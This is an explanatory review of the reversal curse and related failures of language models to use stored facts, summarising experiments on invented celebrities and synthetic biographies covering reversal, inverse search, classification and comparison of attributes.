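# The reversal curse and related failures of language models to use stored facts

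## What does it mean for a model to store a fact but fail to use it?

The reversal curse is a failure of large language models to use a fact in the opposite order from how they learned it. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often cannot produce A when asked about B. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. The reversal curse is one of several failures in which a model can recite a fact but cannot search by it, classify it, compare it with another fact or chain it to a second one.

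Language models predict text one token at a time. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A typical vocabulary has 50,000 to 200,000 of them (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*). Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write an answer, it picks one, adds it to the text and predicts again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually came next in existing text becomes more probable. Models that predict only from left to right in this way are called autoregressive.

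This procedure does not store facts in a separate place. If a model continues "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with "Hodgenville", it does so because training on sentences about Lincoln changed its weights. A fact held in the weights is called a stored, or parametric, fact. A user can also put a fact in the prompt, the text that the model receives along with the question, and then the weights need not contain it. The reversal curse concerns only stored facts. Berglund and colleagues report that GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when "A is B" is in the prompt.

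Facts enter a model's weights during two stages of training, pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller dataset, such as questions with their answers. Experimenters can add new facts at either stage. Berglund and colleagues used fine-tuning to keep costs down, while other groups have pretrained small models from scratch.

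The network is a transformer, a stack of layers that run in a fixed order. It keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of the text, and every layer adds an update to those vectors. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block transforms the vector at each position separately (*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, 2025). Work cited in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) suggests that stored facts sit mostly in the MLP blocks of a few neighbouring layers. One pass through the stack produces one new token. Any reasoning the model does without writing it down, called latent reasoning, has to happen inside the network before the answer comes out. A model that writes intermediate steps as text before it answers, called chain of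 thought (CoT), runs another pass for each token of those steps.

### Six questions about four facts

Take four invented facts, each from a separate training document:

- Dorrit Payne works for Halvard Tools.
- Halvard Tools has its head office in Corran.
- Dorrit Payne was born in October.
- Ivo Marsh was born in March.

Each sentence pairs an entity with an attribute, so one can treat a relation, such as a person's employer or birth month, as a function f that takes an entity a and returns the attribute f(a). Six kinds of question then correspond to six operations on stored functions.

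| Kind of question | Example | Operation | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward lookup | Which company does Dorrit Payne work for? | f(a) | Halvard Tools |
| Reversal | Who works for Halvard Tools? | f⁻¹(v), where v is the attribute | Dorrit Payne |
| Inverse search | Who was born in October and works for Halvard Tools? | the a for which f₁(a) = v₁ and f₂(a) = v₂ | Dorrit Payne |
| Classification | Was Dorrit Payne born in an even month? | c(f(a)) | Yes |
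| Comparison | Was Dorrit Payne born later in the year than Ivo Marsh? | h(f(a), f(b)) | Yes |
| Two-hop | In which city does Dorrit Payne's employer have its head office? | g(f(a)) | Corran |

The notation describes what a question asks for. It doesn't imply that the network contains anything like a table of f, or that it works through the operation in steps. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) uses the same notation for two-hop questions, and treats as an open question whether a model that answers one correctly has computed the inner value along the way.

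Reversal and inverse search both run f backwards. Given Halvard Tools, f⁻¹ returns a single person only if nobody else works there. For this reason, Berglund and colleagues wrote descriptions that each fit one person. In a large population, one attribute seldom identifies a person, so an inverse search may have to supply several attributes.

Classification and two-hop questions both apply one function to the output of another, but the outer functions differ. The rule c maps twelve months to two possible answers, so a modest number of examples should be enough to teach it. The function g is another set of stored facts, one for each company, and the model has to retrieve the right one using a name that isn't in the question. That middle term, here Halvard Tools, is called the bridge entity. In the *Physics of Language Models* paper on knowledge manipulation, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) use "manipulation"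 for questions whose answers are functions of stored facts. Their test cases include classification, comparison and inverse search.

### Why the facts are invented

A commercial chatbot's answers to these questions about real people are hard to interpret. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in the conference version of the *Physics of Language Models* paper, give the example of asking whether Joe Biden was born in an odd year. A right answer may mean that the model combined his birth year with the fact that 1942 is not odd, or that the training text contained the question or an equivalent one, such as whether the year is divisible by 2. A wrong answer is a failure to use a stored fact only if the model has learned both the birth year and what "odd" means but cannot combine them. It may instead never have stored the birth year or never have learned what "odd" means.

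Filtering the training text does not solve this problem, because no filter will catch every version of a question. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in the *Physics of Language Models* paper on storage and extraction, point out that the question about Lincoln's birthplace might appear in French, in broken grammar, or as a question about the city where he grew up. Two-hop questions have the same problem. Some web page may state outright who the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" is, and a model trained on that page could answer without combining two facts.

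When experimenters invent facts about someone like Dorrit Payne, whom nobody on the web has written about, they control every sentence that mentions those facts. They can therefore make sure that the training text doesn't contain the test questions or their equivalents. Invented facts may still resemble real ones by chance. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) notes that Berglund and colleagues paired their fictitious names and descriptions at random to avoid conflict with the pretraining text.

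Experiments with invented facts may not resemble the way real models learn. A model might fail to use facts that appeared only in fine-tuning, yet succeed with facts that appeared in pretraining. Balesni and colleagues warn against such spurious failures as well as spurious successes. The warning applies most to fine-tuning experiments and less to models pretrained from scratch on invented facts, though those models are small by current standards.

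### A hundred thousand people who do not exist

The largest set of invented facts in this literature comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who generated profiles of 100,000 people. Each person has a unique full name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and the employer's city. A program drew the first five independently and at random, from lists that included 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 companies. The employer determines the sixth. Apart from that pair, no attribute helps predict another.

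A basic biography consists of six sentences, one for each attribute, and the program picks each sentence from about 50 templates. One entry begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996." The next five sentences call her "she" and give her birthplace (Princeton), university (MIT), major (Communications), employer (Meta Platforms) and work city (Menlo Park). The attributes always appear in this order. Allen-Zhu and Li also had Llama, a language model from Meta, write a more natural set of biographies for the same people.

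There are six questions about each person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" In the main experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a model from scratch on everyone's biographies, fine-tuned it on the questions and answers for half of the people, and tested it on questions about the other half. Fine-tuning exposes the model to the form of the questions thousands of times, so unfamiliar wording cannot explain a wrong answer. The model also cannot answer correctly by recalling a memorized question-answer pair, because it was never trained on questions about anyone in the test half. Later experiments on classification, comparison and inverse search use the same design.

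*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapted these biographies for its experiments because no fact in them follows from the others, which separates recall from reasoning. It also cites evidence that small models trained on such data store and use facts much as large ones do. This gives some reason to think the results apply to larger models, but it doesn't show that they hold for the strongest models of 2026.

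### Storing is not yet extracting

A model can fail even at f(a), the plain forward lookup, which requires no manipulation of the fact. Allen-Zhu and Li first pretrained a model on a single biography of each person, with the sentences in a fixed order. During pretraining the model learned to predict the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy, so it could recite the biographies. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered those questions almost perfectly, but its mean accuracy on questions about the other half was 9.7%.

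That average overstates how well the model did, because more than half of it comes from the 33% accuracy on birth dates, the one attribute that always came directly after the name. Larger models did not help (the largest had 682 million weights and went through the biographies 1,350 times), and neither did a range of fine-tuning settings.

Varying the pretraining text did help. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and the sentences in shuffled order, accuracy on the test half rose to 96.6%. Rewording and shuffling also helped separately. Five reworded biographies in the fixed order gave 41%, and five shuffles of the same six sentences gave 70%. A single biography in shuffled order gave only 4.4%, worse than the fixed order, so the model has to see the same fact after several different lead-ins.

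Allen-Zhu and Li explain this with probes, small classifiers that they trained to read attributes off the network's internal vectors. In the model trained on one biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the words directly before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In the model trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, probes for all six attributes were close to 100% accurate before the first attribute appeared.

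In the notation above, the second model has learned f(a), where a is the person's name. The first has learned a function with the wrong argument, all of the preceding sentences together. It has learned that whoever was born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, and studied Communications at MIT works for Meta Platforms. A question that contains only her name doesn't give that function enough input to return an answer.

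Two further results suggest that models in ordinary use can answer questions about stored facts more often than the 9.7% figure implies. When pretraining included the questions and answers for half the people alongside the biographies, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography each. Allen-Zhu and Li also added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, which raised accuracy on people with unvaried biographies from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general English text instead did not have this effect. Web text describes well-known people many times and in many ways, so a model trained on it probably resembles the model in the celebrity experiment more than one trained without the celebrities.

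A model that cannot return f(a) will not return c(f(a)) either, so a failure to manipulate a fact is informative only if the model can recall that fact. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore start their classification and comparison experiments from models that have trained on the five varied biographies. These models give birth dates with nearly 100% accuracy and majors with 98%, so when one fails to say whether someone was born in an even month, the reason is not that it cannot recall the month.

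### Measures of success

Most of the experiments use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer. Allen-Zhu and Li give no credit for synonyms or partial answers. Berglund and colleagues likewise check the model's most probable output against the right name or description. Exact match is harsher on long descriptions than on names, since a description has more words to get wrong. It also doesn't measure partial learning. If training raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the score would still be zero.

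Comparing likelihoods can reveal traces of a fact that a model has stored but fails to use. Berglund and colleagues give the model a description d and compare the probability of the correct name, P(n | d), with that of a random name from the same dataset, P(n_r | d). If training has taught the model anything about the link in that direction, the correct name should have a higher probability on average. Balesni and colleagues run a similar check with the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to an answer. They compare the loss on the correct answers with the loss on answers shuffled at random among the questions. If the two losses are equal, the model is no better at predicting the correct answers than the shuffled ones.

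Interpreting any accuracy also requires the chance level, the score a model could reach without the stored fact. For a yes-or-no question about even months, it is 50%. For the comparison of birth months, it is 54.2% (13/24), because a model that always says "No" is right when two people share a birth month (1/12 of cases) and in half of the remaining cases (11/24). For the employer's city, it is 13.7%, the share of companies with headquarters in New York. For inverse search, a random guess at the first name succeeds only about 0.25% of the time, because the dataset draws first names from a pool of 400. An accuracy of 54% would therefore be far above chance on inverse search but no better than chance on the comparison of birth months.

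## What happens when a stored fact is asked for from its other end?

Berglund and colleagues demonstrated the reversal curse by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-3 on short sentences about fictitious celebrities. The facts fall into three groups of 30. In the name-first group, the name precedes the description, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'." The description-first group reverses this order, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne." Each fact in the both-orders group appears in both orders, in separate documents.

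Each fact had 30 wordings, all in the same order, except in the both-orders group, where each fact had 30 wordings in each order. Berglund and colleagues included that group so that the models could learn from examples that a fact stated in one order is often stated in the other too. They did not test the models on it.

They then asked the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, about each fact in ten phrasings it had not seen in training. For description-first facts, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question supplied the description. For name-first facts, it gave the right description 50.0% of the time when the question supplied the name. This score was lower partly because exact match is harsher on descriptions. When the questions reversed the training order, accuracy was 0.1% for the description-first facts and 0.0% for the name-first facts.

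Berglund and colleagues also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random one for name-first facts, using three training runs at each of four GPT-3 model sizes. None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference, and in eleven the correct name was slightly less probable, on average, than the random one. The runs all used the same 30 facts, so they are not independent, but they give no sign of a weak association that exact-match scoring would have missed.

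Berglund and colleagues argue that this is a failure even though training rewards a model for predicting text and not for drawing inferences. A model could infer that "B is A" and still give the sentence a low probability if people seldom wrote it, but they say that people do write it. Writers vary the order of their sentences, so a text that contains "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" is more likely than other text to contain the same fact with her name at the end. A good predictor of text would therefore give the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original, but GPT-3 did not.

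### What did not help

Berglund and colleagues tried to make the effect disappear, since a negative result may only mean that the experimenters chose the wrong settings. The both-orders group and the 30 wordings per fact were part of this effort. They also made these changes:

- They varied the learning rate and the batch size, both for the smallest GPT-3 and for Llama-7b, which has 7 billion weights. Reverse accuracy stayed near zero throughout.
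- They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 wordings per fact. The smallest GPT-3 then scored 99.9% on description-first facts in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse.
- They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights alone and trains a few extra input vectors. Llama-7b learned the one fact they gave it, but in reverse it predicted the right completion no better after the matching prompt than after an unrelated one.

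Berglund and colleagues also changed the content from descriptions to instructions. The new dataset had 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". Some models learned instructions that put the question first ("Answer <question> with <answer>"), and others learned instructions that put the answer first ("Answer with <answer> when you see <question>"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training text also contained the question followed directly by its answer, to show the models what following an instruction looks like. They then asked the models the remaining 100 questions.

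Llama-1 models of three sizes answered more than 80% of these questions correctly after training on instructions that gave the question before the answer, but less than 7% when the instructions gave the answer first. Both sets of models were tested with the same kind of prompt, a question with a blank for the answer, so the difference has to come from the order of the training text. The few correct answers after answer-first training were probably guesses. The answers fit their questions in meaning, so a model that responds to a question about books with some book title from its training data will occasionally be right.

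The same models can reverse a fact given in the prompt, though even the largest cannot reverse a sentence it was trained on. Berglund and colleagues tested GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, by putting a fact in the prompt after three worked examples and asking for it the other way round. All four models scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest scored 96.67% in one of them.

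### Finding one person among 100,000

In the experiments so far, each question reverses a single pairing of a name with a description. Allen-Zhu and Li used their synthetic biographies to study a broader version of the problem. Each biography opens with the person's name, so a question that gives attributes and asks for the name reverses the order of the training text.

They set ten such tasks, made up of five sets of clues. For each set, one task asks for the person's first name and another for the full name:

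| Clues in the question | Example |
|---|---|
| Birth date | October 2, 1996 |
| Birth date and birth city | the above, in Princeton |
| Major, university and employer | Communications, MIT, Meta Platforms |
| Major, university, employer and birth city | the above, and Princeton |
| All six attributes | everything in the biography except the name |

Some of these questions have several right answers, because people can share a birth date. Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge this but note that a model capable of inverse search should still score well above zero. Shared attributes also cannot explain failure on the longer sets of clues. There are about 7.9 million possible combinations of major, university and company and only 100,000 people, so those three attributes will nearly always identify one person.

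The models' accuracy was nevertheless close to zero, even on the easiest task, which gives all six attributes and asks only for a first name. This was true whether the models saw the questions during fine-tuning or alongside the biographies in pretraining, although the pretraining method had greatly improved forward lookup. Accuracy also stayed close to zero with five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, with the Llama or Mistral architecture, and with a dataset 50 times as large and models 5.5 times as large.

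In each of these experiments, the models had also trained on the ten questions and their answers for half of the people. Each question-answer pair states the attributes first and the name last. Even after training on about 50,000 people described in this reverse order, the models could not identify anyone in the other half. Berglund and colleagues tried the same idea with 30 people in their both-orders group, and it failed in the same way.

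To check that the tasks were not too hard, Allen-Zhu and Li built four control datasets in which the name comes later. In one, the biography begins "The person was born on October 2, 1996" and gives the name at the start of the second sentence. In another, the name first appears in the third sentence. In the last two, it comes at the end, after all six attributes, which are in a fixed order in one dataset and shuffled in the other. They found that accuracy on the test half improved once some attributes preceded the name. Asking for the name from those attributes is then no longer an inverse search, because the question follows the order of the training text. The controls show that models of this size can learn to get from attributes to a name when the attributes come first in the training text.

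One of the failed datasets repeats the person's full name at the start of every sentence, so from the second sentence on, the name follows some of the person's attributes. The repetition did not help, probably because a model can predict the later mentions by copying the name from the first sentence, without using the attributes. So the name's first appearance has to come after the attributes, which makes the direction of training an obvious possible cause of the failure.

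### One failure or two?

These experiments test more than facts of the form "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) gives a more general definition. Training presents a fact A R B, where R is some relation, and the test asks for A given B under the inverse relation R⁻¹. Swapping the two names does not always produce a valid inverse. "Dorrit Payne works for Halvard Tools" does not imply that Halvard Tools works for Dorrit Payne, so a model that does not make that inference is correct. The valid inverse is that Halvard Tools employs her.

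By this definition, an inverse search with one clue is a reversal. The fact "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" has the form A R B, and the question "Who was born on October 2, 1996?" asks for A. The only difference is that an inverse search may return several people.

An inverse search with several clues requires more than reversing single facts. Suppose a model could reverse every fact in the biographies perfectly. Given the month October, it could retrieve about 8,300 of the 100,000 people, and given one of the 263 companies, about 380. A question that mentions both has around 32 right answers, and to give one of them the model must find where the two groups overlap. Being able to reverse each fact doesn't guarantee that the model could do this in one pass through the network, so completely fixing the reversal curse might still leave inverse search partly unsolved.

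That second difficulty cannot explain the results, however. Accuracy was close to zero even on questions that give only a birth date, where there is nothing to combine. The improvement in the control datasets also came from changing the order of the text, which did not make the clues easier to combine. The best reading of the evidence is that Berglund and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li found the same failure, and that inverse search adds a difficulty that these experiments could not measure, because the models failed even without it. Allen-Zhu and Li describe the reversal curse as a similar result from a concurrent study.

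### Real parents and real books

Researchers who test models on real facts cannot control the training text, but they can show whether users of commercial models will run into the problem. Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular celebrities on IMDb, a film database, and asked GPT-4 for their parents. It named the parent 79% of the time, giving 1,573 pairs of a child and a parent. When they gave GPT-4 each parent's name and asked for a child, it named the celebrity 33% of the time. GPT-4 could say, for instance, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son.

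The two percentages describe different sets of questions. The reverse questions covered only the pairs that GPT-4 had itself supplied, so its forward accuracy on those pairs was 100% by construction, and the real drop is from 100% to 33%. Berglund and colleagues also scored the reverse questions generously. Because a parent may have several children, they asked each question ten times and counted a success if GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once.

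Llama-1 base models were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Berglund and colleagues repeated the test on them because the drop in GPT-4 could have had a different cause. GPT-4 may have avoided questions about people like Mary Lee Pfeiffer because OpenAI trained it to protect private individuals. The Llama-1 base models have had no such training.

Allen-Zhu and Li ran similar tests on GPT-4 with several kinds of text:

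| Forward question | Accuracy | Inverse question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next sentence in *Pride and Prejudice* | 65.9% | Preceding sentence | 0.8% |
| Next sentence in Jane Austen's other five novels | 31.7–42.7% | Preceding sentence | 0.3–0.9% |
| Birth date of a person on Wikipedia | 99% | Person with a given birth date, birthplace and occupation | 42% |
| Second line of a famous Chinese couplet | 66.5% | First line | 7.3% |
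| Last character of a four-character Chinese idiom | 90.6% | First character | 17.6% |

For the novels, Allen-Zhu and Li used only pairs of neighbouring sentences of 50 to 300 characters each, which excludes short lines that could occur anywhere. The *Pride and Prejudice* figures come from 2,873 pairs. The older GPT-3.5 scored 14.4% forward and 0.5% in reverse on the same novel. GPT-4 had memorized far more of the book than GPT-3.5 but was not noticeably better at recalling it in reverse.

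Although Allen-Zhu and Li group all of these tasks under inverse search, most of them are closer to reversals. A sentence in a novel has one predecessor, and asking for it doesn't involve combining several clues. Only the Wikipedia task in the table combines clues, and it has the highest inverse score, which includes half credit for answers with only the first name or the surname right. A likely explanation is that every copy of *Pride and Prejudice* has its sentences in the same order, while the web contains many statements about well-known people that put a date, a place or an occupation before the name. If so, the inverse scores depend on how often the training text states a fact the other way round, and are weak evidence of whether a model can reverse a fact by itself.

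People also find backward recall difficult. Few readers who know a passage of Austen by heart could name the sentence before a given one, and Berglund and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people recalled sequences less well backwards than forwards. The idiom task is meant to show that models have a difficulty most people don't. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate, without having tested anyone, that an average Chinese speaker with a middle-school education would supply the missing first character more than 80% of the time. GPT-4 supplies it 17.6% of the time, and its accuracy is 36.1%, 76.7% and 90.6% when the second, third or fourth character is missing. Berglund and colleagues say they know of no effect in humans as stark as the one in their fine-tuned models, which showed no backward recall at all.

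### Evidence from pretraining

GPT-4's training text is secret, and the invented celebrities appeared only in fine-tuning. Grosse and colleagues (2023) give more direct evidence about ordinary pretraining. As Berglund and colleagues describe it, the study examined pretrained models with up to 52 billion weights using influence functions, which estimate how much a model's output would change if an example were added to its training data. Grosse and colleagues took prompts with known completions, such as "The first President of the United States was" followed by "George Washington", and looked for the training examples that most increased the probability of the completion.

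Training examples that mentioned the two parts of a fact in the same order as the prompt had far more influence on the model's completion than examples that mentioned them in reverse. The reversed examples seemed to help only by making the words of the completion more likely in general. The same pattern held for translation from English into Mandarin, where examples with the English text first had much more influence than those with the Mandarin first.

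Berglund and colleagues note that Grosse and colleagues' calculation relies on a series of approximations to the classical influence function, which they consider well justified, and that others cannot check the results because the models are private. Still, Grosse and colleagues measured the influence of real pretraining text, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained their models from scratch, and both found the same effect that Berglund and colleagues found in fine-tuning. This makes it unlikely that the reversal curse is an artefact of fine-tuning on a small dataset.

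### When the answer is among the options

Models that can't produce a name from its description can often pick it out in a multiple-choice question. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* reports results for six chat models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, fine-tuned on the name-first and description-first sentences from Berglund and colleagues. For name-first facts, the models scored below 4% when an open question gave the description and asked for the name. When the same question came with four names to choose from, they picked the right one 65% to 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

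For description-first facts, the models scored 85% to 94% on open questions that required the name, but only 22% to 31%, close to chance, when they had to choose the name from a list of four. They also scored close to chance when the question gave the name and the options were descriptions.

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* explains this by proposing that, when a prompt contains both names and descriptions, models are biased toward starting their recall from the names. To test this, the experimenters asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. The fact they wrote had a name as its subject in at least 70% of cases, usually far more, and in over 90% of cases with real celebrities. One Llama 2 model had learned that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. When asked to match that description to one of four names, it wrote that Xavier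 Pendleton is the composer and chose him.

This bias explains both halves of the result. After name-first training, a model can recall the description for each name in the list of options, which is the direction it learned, and choose the name whose description matches the question. After description-first training, recall that starts from a name fails because the model never learned to go from names to descriptions. The model could in principle start from the description instead, but it seldom did in these tests.

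*Delving into the Reversal Curse* takes the multiple-choice scores as evidence that models understand the equivalence of A and B but are weak at backward recall. A link that runs only from the name to the description could also explain the scores, because the model could look up the description for each name in the options and choose the one that matches. The scores do show that models can answer description-to-name questions in multiple-choice format, so a user who can list the candidates can often get the right answer.

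Further training did not remove the bias. Extending fine-tuning from 3 epochs (passes through the data) to 20 left multiple-choice scores for description-first facts at about chance. Adding multiple-choice questions about other invented celebrities, with or without written reasoning, improved answers about those celebrities but not about the original ones.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Most of the results so far come from models that are several years old. Allen-Zhu and Li reported that GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B still failed on individual examples of inverse search in October 2024. They also say they verified their counterexamples on Gemini 2.0 and on Claude 3.5 and 3.7, but they give no figures for these models.

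In controlled experiments, newer models given ordinary training also fail to recall facts in reverse. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a Google model from 2025, on three sets of invented facts, including the celebrities of Berglund and colleagues. They trained the model on many facts in both directions and tested it on others it had seen only in the forward direction. With ordinary next-token training, accuracy in reverse was near 0%. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports a near-zero success rate for a 1-billion-weight model trained only on forward facts. Both papers also describe changes to the training that raise accuracy in reverse.

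Coda-Forno and colleagues also trained a small transformer from scratch on 20,000 facts about a world of 1,000 entities and 20 relations, each with its own inverse. The training data gave 19,800 of the facts in both directions and the other 200 only forwards. On those 200, the model's reverse accuracy was again near zero. If a model could learn the general rule that facts are reversible from examples in both orders, it should have done so here, since 99% of the facts appeared in both orders and the sentences contained almost nothing else.

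Much larger models do far better on real facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, among them GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A direct question names the entity that the Wikipedia article mentions first and asks for the second, and a reverse question names the second and asks for the first. For example, if an article on the band Oasis mentions the club where it played its first gig, the direct question is "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and the reverse question is "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?"

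Calderon and colleagues first checked whether a model had stored each fact. They gave it the article's text up to the point where the second entity appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro passed this check for 95% to 98% of the facts. Calderon and colleagues then compared the two directions on stored facts only, and counted a question as answered if more than half of the gradable responses were right. Without written reasoning, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. All models except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 points to 2.

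A gap of 9 points is small next to GPT-3's drop from 96.7% to 0.1%, but the two numbers measure different things. Calderon and colleagues know the order of the entities in one Wikipedia article, but not how often the rest of GPT-5's training text mentions the club before the band. Berglund and colleagues expected large, varied training sets to mask the reversal curse, because useful facts tend to appear many times and in different orders. GPT-5's scores could therefore mean either that it can now reverse facts it saw in only one order, or that it saw most of these facts in both orders. The results for Gemma 3 4B make the second explanation more plausible, although that model is much smaller than GPT-5 and may differ from it in this respect.

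Calderon and colleagues also tried multiple-choice versions of their questions. Nine models did better on the reverse questions than on the direct ones, and the other four showed little difference. They conclude that the models have learned the association in both directions and that only recall fails in reverse. The objection to the multiple-choice results in *Delving into the Reversal Curse* also applies here. A model given "Oasis" as an option can recall where Oasis first played, without having to recall the band from the club.

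A limited search found no reversal tests of models newer than the 13 that Calderon and colleagues examined, and none with published figures for any Claude model. It also found no controlled test of a frontier model, in which the experimenters know that a fact appeared in only one order in the training text. Without such a test, we can't tell whether the strongest models have overcome the reversal curse or only seem to have because their training text states the facts in both orders.

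## Can a model classify or compare attributes it has memorised?

Unlike reversal and inverse search, classification and comparison follow the order of the training text. They give the model a person's name, as the biographies do, and ask for something that follows from a stored attribute. If direction were the only difficulty, a model that can recall the attribute should answer these questions easily. Allen-Zhu and Li's models often failed them, and some failed the even simpler task of giving only part of an attribute.

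### The year without the date

A model that can say Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, may be unable to give the year alone. In their slides on this work, Allen-Zhu and Li report 100% accuracy for the full date and 20% for the year. Models that could give nearly everyone's birth month gave the correct day of the month alone 82.3% of the time.

The likely reason is that a model predicts a date one token at a time. In GPT-2's vocabulary, the month, day and year are each a single token, and the biographies always put them in that order. By the time the model has to predict "1996", the text already contains "October 2". The month and day don't determine the year, because the dataset has only 336 combinations of them and about 300 people share each one, so the model also has to use the name. But it has learned to get the year from the name, month and day together, and a question about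 the year gives only the name. Shuffling the sentences of a biography doesn't change the order within the date.

A similar failure occurs when a model is asked for two attributes and one depends on the other. A model can answer "Meta Platforms; Menlo Park" when asked for Anya's employer and then the city she works in, but it may fail when asked for the city first. The slides give 98% for the first order and 5% for the second. The gap appears when every biography names the company before the city. Because the company determines the city, the model can predict the city from 263 company-city pairs instead of storing a city for each of 100,000 people.

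Probes support this explanation. Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on five reworded biographies per person, with the sentences in a fixed order and the person's full name in every sentence. Before any attribute had appeared in the text, a probe could predict the first token of the company from the model's internal vectors with 98.1% accuracy, but the first token of the city with only 58.8%. Accuracy for the city was still only 72.0% just before the company's name, and reached 99.9% after it.

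When the sentences are shuffled, the city sometimes comes first, and the model must learn to predict it from the name. Accuracy is then nearly perfect in both orders. Pairs of unrelated attributes, such as birthplace and employer, are also easy to recall in either order if the model can recall each one separately. Allen-Zhu and Li call these results preliminary evidence that a model must write down one stored value before using it to reach another.

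### Even months and lucky majors

To test classification and comparison, Allen-Zhu and Li took the models trained on five varied biographies per person and fine-tuned them on questions about 2,500 to 50,000 people, with direct answers. They then tested the models on the other half of the dataset.

Some questions are about the birth month's number, such as whether it is even or what remains after dividing it by 6. Majors aren't naturally numbered, so each of the 100 has an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99. Computer Science has 0, Communications 28 and Music 99. The comparison questions ask which of two people has the later birth month or the luckier major, and by how much.

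| Question | Chance | Accuracy after 10,000 people | Accuracy after 50,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 95.3% |
| Remainder of the month divided by 6 | 16.7% | 76.4% | 98.2% |
| Month as a number | 8.3% | 91.6% | 99.4% |
| Remainder of the major's score divided by 5 | 20.0% | 23.6% | 31.6% |
| Major's score | 1.0% | 30.1% | 91.7% |
| Is A's birth month later than B's? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 85.6% |
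| A's month minus B's | 8.3% | 18.8% | 67.2% |
| Is A's major luckier than B's? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 53.9% |
| A's score minus B's | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The results for months show that the models can learn the task, but slowly. The slides simplify the paper's figures by giving 50% for parity without written steps. The paper reports 60.4% accuracy with the smallest training set, rising steadily with larger ones. The results for majors are much worse, although the same models recall majors with 98% accuracy.

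Allen-Zhu and Li also ran the comparisons on a Mistral model 5.5 times as large, pretrained on data about 5 million people. They write that ranking majors barely beats guessing even with 2.5 million training samples, but their table shows 69.7% accuracy, against a chance level of 50.5%. That is a small improvement for so much data, but it is clearly above chance. Subtraction stayed at chance, with 1.2% accuracy.

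Other changes to the fine-tuning, such as using longer answers or putting a row of filler words before the answer, made no noticeable difference. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small additions to some of them, here in the attention and embedding layers. Fine-tuning all the weights gave worse results, which suggests that the models didn't fail just because LoRA's additions are poorly suited to learning a rule.

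### How many examples should be enough?

A model that has the birth month available needs to learn only twelve facts to answer the parity question, one for each month. Twelve people with different birth months would supply them. A random draw needs about 37 people on average to include every month. With 10,000 people, the model sees each month more than 800 times, but it still gives the wrong answer for about one in four held-out people.

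The training data doesn't state that the answer depends on the birth month, so the model also has to rule out other attributes, such as the birth city or the university. This should not add much to the number of examples an efficient learner needs, because after a few hundred people the month predicts every answer and the other attributes predict almost none.

The same reasoning gives 144 cases for ranking months, one for each ordered pair, and 10,000 for ranking majors. A model that learned a single order for all the majors would need far fewer. By this standard, 2.5 million samples should be ample.

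The table also shows that the models learned to give a month's number sooner than they learned to say whether it was even, although the number determines the answer. The gap was much larger for majors. After training on 50,000 people, the model gave the exact score 91.7% of the time but the remainder after division by 5 only 31.6% of the time, even though the remainder can be worked out from the score.

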